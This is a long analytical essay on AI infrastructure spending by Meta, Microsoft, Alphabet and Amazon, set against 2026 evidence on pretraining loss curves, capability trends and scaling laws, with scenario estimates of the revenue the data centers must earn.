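Fitzgerald also counts how often executives say "superintelligence" on each earnings call. In October, the count was zero for both Amazon and Alphabet, but Zuckerberg uses the word in Meta's official results. The difference probably reflects what each company sells as much as what its executives believe, since Amazon's customers want reliable services and Alphabet's chief executive had just failed to convince investors about costs.

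### Meta's spending without a cloud to defend

Meta, which has no cloud business, spent a larger share of its revenue on capex in the third quarter than any of the three large cloud companies. This suggests that the cloud companies aren't spending so heavily mainly to protect their cloud customers. If they were, a similar company without a cloud business would probably spend much less.

| Company | Capex as a share of company revenue | Growth in capex in a year | Change in cloud share |
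|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54% | 80% | no significant cloud business |
| Microsoft | 49% | about 30% | down 1 point |
| Alphabet | 40% | 114% | up 3 points |
| Amazon | 39% | 118% | down 3 points |

Amazon's capex is a low percentage of its revenue partly because its retail business sells so much. AWS alone spent $51.1 billion on capex, more than its $46 billion of revenue. Microsoft and Alphabet are fairer comparisons for Meta, which still spends a higher percentage of its revenue on capex than either.

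In October 2025, Zuckerberg told investors that outside companies had asked to buy compute from Meta, and that selling it was an option if Meta built too much. Meta hadn't sold any by then. A year later, it isn't among the cloud companies with a market share of about 1% or more in Synergy's data, according to Haranas. Any sales of capacity in the third quarter were therefore probably small compared with Meta's $34.9 billion of capex.

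Meta also buys capacity from its supposed rivals. Amazon lists it among the companies that signed new AWS agreements since the previous earnings report. Amazon gives no details, so the agreement could cover AI chips, ordinary processors or both. Meta could still rent from AWS while preparing to enter the cloud market, but the agreement makes it less likely that Meta has much idle capacity.

Defending cloud share therefore can't explain Meta's budget, and heavy spending doesn't require a cloud business. It seems more likely that Meta is spending to train frontier models and to run the AI that chooses which posts and advertisements people see. It may also be defending its share of people's time. If people used ChatGPT instead of Instagram, Meta would lose advertising revenue, so it has a reason to offer an assistant even if the assistant loses money.

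Meta's example doesn't show that the cloud companies have the same motives. Amazon has no comparable social network to improve, and could be spending a similar amount for different reasons. There are only four companies, and they differ in size, cash flow and access to electricity, so almost any theory will fit two or three of them. Their decisions also aren't independent. They watch one another's budgets and compete for the same memory chips, and several sell to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

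The changes in share are also hard to interpret. Amazon more than doubled its capex and lost three percentage points of share, while Alphabet increased its capex by almost the same percentage and gained three. Microsoft, whose spending grew the slowest, lost one. Losing customers can lead a company to build more, but spending also affects share once the new capacity opens. A single year of data can't separate the two effects.

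### Microsoft's slowdown in 2025

Microsoft is the only one of the four known to have let a large amount of business go to rivals. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported in February 2025 that Microsoft had canceled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of U.S. data-center capacity. In March, they estimated that Microsoft had given up about 2 gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe over the previous six months. By their account, Google took over some of the sites abroad and Meta took some in the United States. In April, Microsoft paused a $1 billion plan to build data centers in Licking County, Ohio.

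TD Cowen attributed the retreat largely to Microsoft's decision not to support more of OpenAI's training. Microsoft had already stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025, keeping only a right of first refusal, which let it match other suppliers' offers for new capacity. On the day of that change, OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to build data centers with Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and others. It later signed its very large contract with Oracle.

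Microsoft described the changes as ordinary adjustments to the pace of its building. Nadella later explained that he wanted a flexible fleet and hadn't wanted Microsoft to become mainly a host for a single company. TD Cowen's explanation and Nadella's are compatible, because OpenAI wanted very large training sites quickly and Microsoft didn't want to devote so much of its fleet to them.

Despite the cancellations, Microsoft kept its plan to spend $80 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, and it ended up spending about $88 billion. It changed what it bought more than how much it spent, so the budget doesn't support the view of some observers that the company had lost faith in AI.

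By the autumn of 2025, Microsoft was short of capacity. It had agreed to rent from neoclouds, including a contract worth at least $17.4 billion with Nebius, and in November it added one for $9.7 billion with IREN. It also kept much of OpenAI's business. In October 2025, it gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, while OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services.

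The shortage was still affecting Microsoft a year later. It had forecast more than $50 billion of capex for the third quarter of 2026, as Bishop reports, but spent $45.2 billion because outside capacity arrived late. Its cloud share had risen to 21% in the last quarter of 2025 before falling to 19%.

By a rough calculation, Microsoft might have given up almost three points of the current market. The one-gigawatt site in the earlier example needed about $9.5 billion of revenue in its first year to pay for itself. At that rate, two gigawatts would bring in about $4.8 billion a quarter. The true loss could be much lower, since some of the sites might not have opened by now and TD Cowen's total is an outside estimate.

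Microsoft gave up the sites and a large customer's work, OpenAI's training, to protect its flexibility. If defending cloud share had been its overriding aim, it would have kept the sites and tried harder to keep the training. Its choice suggests a bet on inference demand from many customers, though a company that cared very much about share could have made the same choice. Microsoft may have been defending the customers it valued most, since a corporate customer who also buys databases, office software and security may be worth more to it than a lab that would rent a whole site at a low margin.

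Microsoft had declined to take on so much of the risk of another company's bet on capability scaling. That decision is only weak evidence of Microsoft's own view of scaling, since the company went on to build Fairwater 2.

### Whether share defense depends on demand for AI

A cloud company can lose customers for lack of AI capacity only if those customers want AI. If businesses lost interest in AI, an AWS customer would have no reason to switch to Microsoft for more AI capacity. A market-share bet therefore depends on some demand for inference.

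A bet on defending market share can depend on much less AI demand than a bet on inference does. Suppose an insurer spends $100 million a year on ordinary cloud services and $5 million on AI. Its provider might lose money on the AI and expect the insurer's use never to grow, but still buy servers for it because losing the insurer would cost far more. An inference bet on the same servers would fail. To justify buying them to defend market share, the provider would need to believe only that the insurer cared enough about AI to leave if it couldn't get it there.

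The amounts suggest that defending market share can justify part of the spending but not most of it. AWS's operating income is running at about $71 billion a year. Under the simplified investment rule, with an average equipment life of eight years and a 10% cost of capital, the $51.1 billion that AWS spent in the third quarter has to earn back about $11.5 billion in its first year, before operating costs. If the new capacity earned nothing itself, it would have to prevent the loss of about 16% of AWS's operating income, and a full year of spending at that pace would have to prevent the loss of about 65%.

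Amazon is unlikely to lose two-thirds of AWS's profit within a year if it stops adding capacity, because companies change clouds slowly. Over a decade, the losses could be much larger, and a point of share will be worth more if the market keeps growing. But the market is growing this fast largely because of AI, so an estimate that relies on that growth already assumes strong demand for inference.

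The cloud companies' profits also suggest that they aren't providing AI at a loss to keep customers. AWS's operating margin rose from about 35% to 39% in a year. Google Cloud's rose from about 24% to 36% while its revenue doubled, and Jassy said that margins on AWS's AI business were improving rapidly. These margins don't yet include the full cost of the new capacity, because companies spread the cost of a server over about six years, starting only when it enters service. If demand fell short, the companies would still have to record that cost, and their margins would fall.

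Defending market share probably affects when cloud companies build and how much spare capacity they keep more than whether they build at all. Amazon, for example, could probably sell labs much of the capacity it reserves for Bedrock and hourly customers. A company that cared only about filling its servers would have less reason to hold any back. The reserve makes it less likely that an ordinary Amazon customer who wants to try AI will have to go to Microsoft or Google.

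## Training results and whether spending fits a pretraining plateau

Demand for AI services has grown while models kept improving. If models stopped improving, whether this year's budgets still made sense would depend on which methods of improvement had stopped working. Training results show which methods still worked in late 2026.

### The plateau reports and GPT-5

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In August it released GPT-5, which did better than GPT-4.5 at coding and many other tasks even though OpenAI had probably trained it with less compute.

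Each generation of GPT before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much training compute as the previous one. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's departure from this pattern to post-training. Until September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then let them match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by cutting pretraining to $20 million and leaving post-training at $2 million.

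OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time, and its rivals were already ahead in coding. So GPT-5 is evidence that post-training was a better use of resources than pretraining in 2025, but not that larger pretraining runs had stopped helping.

Epoch AI expected the change to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, and at that rate a $2 million budget would grow to $200 million in eight months. Once post-training costs as much as pretraining, a developer can no longer triple post-training compute cheaply. Epoch AI therefore predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

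### Pretraining gains in 2026

For years, outsiders had little data on whether pretraining was still improving. Then, on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss is a model's prediction error before any post-training, and OpenAI measures it as log-perplexity. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A log-perplexity of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40%, and 0.761 to about 47%.

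机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) sets OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Log-perplexity before post-training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

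The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in pretraining loss, so post-training and longer reasoning must have produced nearly all of the gain. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, but improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onward. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses and found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. They left out of the fit an unreleased OpenAI model from November, which has reached 0.732.

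Hyperscalers increased their capex by about 70% in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the leading lab's base models were hardly better than GPT-4. Heavy spending was therefore compatible with a near-plateau in pretraining, at least for a year or two. Some companies may have been building because they expected pretraining to recover, as it did.

OpenAI's measurements have weaknesses. The test data come from its own code, so part of the improvement could reflect more code in the training data. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which could distort the early part of the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the whole curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement.

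Anthropic's losses make an artifact less likely, because two labs with different data both made little progress for part of 2024 and 2025 and much more in 2026. Kaplan (2026) published the losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to Pachocki. The two labs' losses are on different scales, so only the changes are comparable. Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 for three successive models from June 2024 to February 2025. It had fallen to 0.250 by April 2026 and 0.237 with Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. An internal model from November reached 0.225.

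### Whether larger runs produced the gains

A lab can lower a model's loss with better data or algorithms as well as with a larger training run, so better base models don't show that larger runs are still worth their cost. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. Without the compute figures, the chart can't show whether Epoch AI's forecast of a larger training run was right.

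Anthropic's disclosures suggest that scale accounted for only a small part of the gains. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many took far fewer. These models include some that advanced the frontier. Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. At the speeds assumed earlier for an H100 and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $220 million, or roughly 2% of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the count includes post-training.

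According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any training run, because algorithms have improved so fast. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If he is right, a company could spend heavily on improving capabilities without needing the largest training cluster.

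Some evidence suggests that size still helps. Fable 5.2 has a larger base model than Opus 5.5, which Anthropic post-trained at about the same time, and it has a lower loss (0.237 against 0.243) and a capability score two points higher. McCandlish's statement covers most models but not all. Vladimir Nesov guesses that the first Fable 5 model used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that the next large pretraining run will use about five times as many. Anthropic has postponed that run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, but evidently still thinks it is worth doing. However, a planned run is weaker evidence than the results of a finished one, and Nesov's figures are an outsider's estimates.

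### Capabilities in 2026

Evidence about what finished models can do is less ambiguous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

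Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's capability index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's unreleased November model scored 186.3, seven points above Fable 5.2.

METR also studied progress inside Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

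These results rule out a capability plateau up to November 2026 and the idea that pretraining has stopped producing better base models. They don't show how much of the improvement came from larger runs, or whether it will continue over the life of the data centers now under construction.

Progress has also been uneven across tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warned that the benchmarks mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Customers who need better judgment may have seen less improvement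 than those who need working code.

### How pretraining could still stall

One way pretraining could stall is through a shortage of new data. The Chinchilla law predicts that a bigger model always helps, but it assumes that developers never run out of fresh text. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, drop that assumption. Their formula for the difficulty a model has left to overcome is

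h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training examples including repeats, and D is the number of unique examples. The first term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the second shrinks as training gets longer. The third grows with model size, because a large model with too little data memorizes its examples instead of learning general patterns. The model's error rises with h.

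With unlimited compute, a developer can make the second term disappear by training for longer. Setting the derivative of the other two terms with respect to N to zero gives the best model size:

N* = (α × a × D^δ ÷ (γ × c))^(1/(α + γ))

Beyond that size, a larger model does worse no matter how long the developer trains it. More unique data raises the best size. If α, γ and δ were all 0.3, doubling the unique data would raise it by about 41%.

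Bryant and Liu tested the formula on four kinds of small model and on five published sets of language-model runs. It predicted the held-out results better than the alternatives in 16 of 18 comparisons. However, each fit applies to one design and one training method. A lab that finds a better algorithm or generates useful synthetic data gets a new curve, so the formula shows how a plateau could happen but can't be used to predict when.

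Larger runs and better algorithms also depend on each other. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes methods that help little in small runs but a great deal in large ones. In its hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If labs stopped making their runs larger, they might find fewer such methods, and progress that looked purely algorithmic would slow too.

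### If pretraining keeps paying

Nearly all current spending can stay worthwhile if larger pretraining runs keep producing more valuable models. Very large clusters and high-capacity links between sites gain value. The main losers are labs that can't afford the next run and cloud companies that depend on those labs for payment. A site owner can probably find another tenant, as SpaceX did.

Companies could eventually be unable to pay for larger training runs, even if those runs would produce better models. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading labs use most of the world's AI compute, increasing their compute fourfold each year would require capital spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. Spending would rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $2 trillion in 2028 and more than $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically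 speeds up economic growth.

### If pretraining stalls but other methods keep working

OpenAI's experience from 2023 to 2025 comes close to this case. Its models' pretraining loss changed little, while post-training and longer reasoning made them much more useful. Inference servers stay valuable in this case because serving customers and running reinforcement learning both require them.

If pretraining plateaued, the equipment that only a very large pretraining run requires would lose most of its value. In the earlier illustration, that equipment was the network joining buildings and sites, about a tenth of the cost. A lab whose main advantage was being able to pay for the largest run would also be worse off, because rivals could reach the same base model later and more cheaply. The lab would then have to compete on post-training.

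Post-training is also limited, because developers have to build the tasks and scoring systems, and reinforcement learning is much easier to apply where a computer can check the result. If progress continued mainly in coding and mathematics, demand might grow quickly among software companies and slowly elsewhere. The spending would then be safer for a cloud company with many software customers than for one that had counted on demand from every industry.

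### If capabilities stall while use spreads

If no method improved the models any more, labs would have little reason to keep doing research on the present scale. They could use their research machines to serve customers instead. The amount of capacity is modest, so this would be unlikely to create a glut.

The lower of the earlier estimates put frontier R&D at about 15% of the world's AI compute. If the other 85% were all serving users, moving that 15% to serving would raise serving capacity by about 18% (15 ÷ 85). With the higher estimate of 21%, the increase would be about 27%. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that rate it grows 18% in about eight weeks and 27% in about 11. In a year when the stock triples, new chips add more than 13 times the capacity that ending all frontier R&D would free under the 15% estimate.

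The shift would be much larger for the labs. A lab that used half of its compute for R&D could immediately double its serving capacity by switching that half to serving. If its compute were quadrupling every year, that doubling would otherwise take six months. The lab would probably have too much capacity for a while and want to cut its purchases or sublet some of the excess.

New construction is therefore a bigger risk to data-center owners than the idle research machines. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI compute added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Without better models, use would still have to spread fast enough to absorb those additions.

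If it did, servers and buildings would pay off, especially those suited to cheap inference. Chip companies could still sell more efficient hardware. The labs would save their research costs but might have to lower their prices. Investors who valued the labs because they expected far more capable models would lose the most.

### What the data centers have to earn

How far use would have to spread depends on how much the equipment has to earn. The midpoint of this year's guidance is $730 billion. If Alphabet's split between servers and data centers applied to all of it, about $475 billion would go to servers, which last six years, and $255 billion to buildings. This estimate assumes that the companies write off the buildings over 20 years.

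- Servers lose $79 billion of value a year.
- Buildings lose $13 billion a year, bringing depreciation to about $92 billion.
- A 10% return on the whole outlay adds $73 billion.

The first year's total is $165 billion. Other assumptions change it as follows.

| Assumption changed | Needed in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | $165 billion |
| Buildings last 40 years | $159 billion |
| Servers last four years | $204 billion |
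| Servers last three years | $244 billion |
| Investors require 7% | $143 billion |
| Investors require 15% | $201 billion |
| Operating costs added, at the rate of the one-gigawatt site | $182 billion |
| Only three-quarters of the spending is for AI | $124 billion |

The life of the servers matters far more than the life of the buildings. If new chips made old ones impossible to rent out after three years, the companies would need almost 50% more revenue.

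OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at about $131 billion a year in October, more than four times the rate at the start of the year, which PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026) puts at about $30 billion. If both labs spent 58% of their revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, data-center owners would get about $76 billion, less than half of what they need for one year's capex.

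The owners also have other customers. Quarterly revenue at AWS, Azure and Google Cloud was about $39 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, or $157 billion at an annual rate. That is close to the $165 billion, even though the total includes Meta's capex and the revenue figure excludes its advertising. But some of the growth came from ordinary cloud services, and some from labs spending investors' money.

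The revenue needed to justify the spending rises every year that the companies keep building. If they spent $730 billion a year for six years, depreciation in the sixth year would be about $551 billion and a 10% return on the remaining value would be about $300 billion. They would therefore need to earn roughly $850 billion from the equipment that year, before operating costs. That is nearly twice the current annual revenue of the three cloud businesses, including non-AI sales. A single year of heavy spending can pay off with demand not far above today's level, but six such years would need demand several times as large.

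### If use levels off too

Further building would lose money if capabilities and use both stopped growing. The only spending clearly worth continuing would be on repairs, replacements and changes that made serving cheaper. The companies could limit their losses by stopping early, since they would then have to recover only the cost of what they had already built.

Most existing sites would keep running because they cost little to operate. The typical one-gigawatt site needs $9.5 billion of revenue in its first year, but revenue could fall about 90% below that before the owner would save money by switching the site off. Owners with idle machines would cut rents toward that lower level, and customers would get very cheap AI.

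Shareholders and lenders who financed the newest sites would take the largest losses on buildings and servers. Labs would owe minimum payments for capacity they couldn't fill, and if a lab went bankrupt, its cloud suppliers would bear the loss. Chipmakers would lose sales even if AI use didn't fall. If the stock of compute triples in a year, new chips make up two-thirds of it at the end of that year. Replacing a stable stock every six years requires only one-sixth of it annually, so orders would eventually settle about 75% below that year's level. They would fall further at first, because most of the installed chips would still be new.

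### Whether a plateau would undercut demand

The case in which capabilities stall but use spreads may be unstable. If the best models stopped improving, rivals would catch up. Customers could then choose among many equally good models, so the labs would have to cut prices. Revenue would stop growing just as data-center owners needed much more of it to pay for new capacity. On this argument, a company that expected a plateau wouldn't build on the present scale, so heavy spending shows that it expects continued progress.

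Prices for a fixed level of quality are already falling fast. PyTorchKR reports that the inference cost of reaching a given score has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 92% a year. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, says this decline is faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. The leading labs have kept their revenue growing partly because customers keep moving to newer, more expensive models. In a plateau, customers would have no newer models to move to. If prices kept falling at the same rate, usage would have to grow almost 13-fold each year to keep revenue level.

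This argument is much weaker against a pretraining plateau than against a capability plateau. A lab can stay ahead through post-training even if its base model is no better than its competitors', and demand can keep growing as the finished models improve. This happened in 2024 and 2025. The hyperscalers also didn't cut their budgets in response to cheaper AI after DeepSeek's release, though capabilities were still rising then.

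The best defense of the spending under a capability plateau is that the price of AI can fall without server rents falling. Suppose customers pay a lab $100, and the lab pays data-center owners $15 to serve those customers and $43 for research and other uses, roughly Anthropic's proportions in 2026. A plateau then ends the $43 of spending, and competition cuts the price of the same work for customers from $100 to $20.

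| | Lab receives | Data-center owners receive |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plateau | $100 | $58 |
| After, with the same use | $20 | $15 |
| After, with 3.9 times as much use | $77 | $58 |

If prices fell 80% and use stayed the same, the owners would lose about three-quarters of their revenue. If use rose 3.9-fold, they would get all of it back, although customers would be spending 23% less than before. The lab would lose nearly all of its margin. The owners could therefore survive a price war that ruined the labs, provided the price cut led customers to use almost four times as much.

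That would only fill the owners' existing capacity. If they also tripled that capacity over the following year and wanted the same rent per machine, use would have to rise nearly twelvefold. Any improvement that let a server do more work would raise the required increase further. The reply is therefore much easier to defend for existing data centers than for continued building at the 2025 rate.

It also requires that price or slow adoption, not the quality of the models, limits use. The evidence is mixed. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and many businesses have barely started. But OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn of 2026 after GPT-6.2 disappointed customers, even though most companies could still have found more work for the models they had.

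If labs cut research quickly but businesses took several years to adopt AI more widely, owners would have idle machines in the meantime. Minimum-payment contracts would cover part of that gap for as long as the labs could pay. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at the end of September would cover almost two years of payments at the level due over the next 12 months. Owners would survive a slow plateau more easily than a sudden one, because they could stop ordering servers before rents fell very far.
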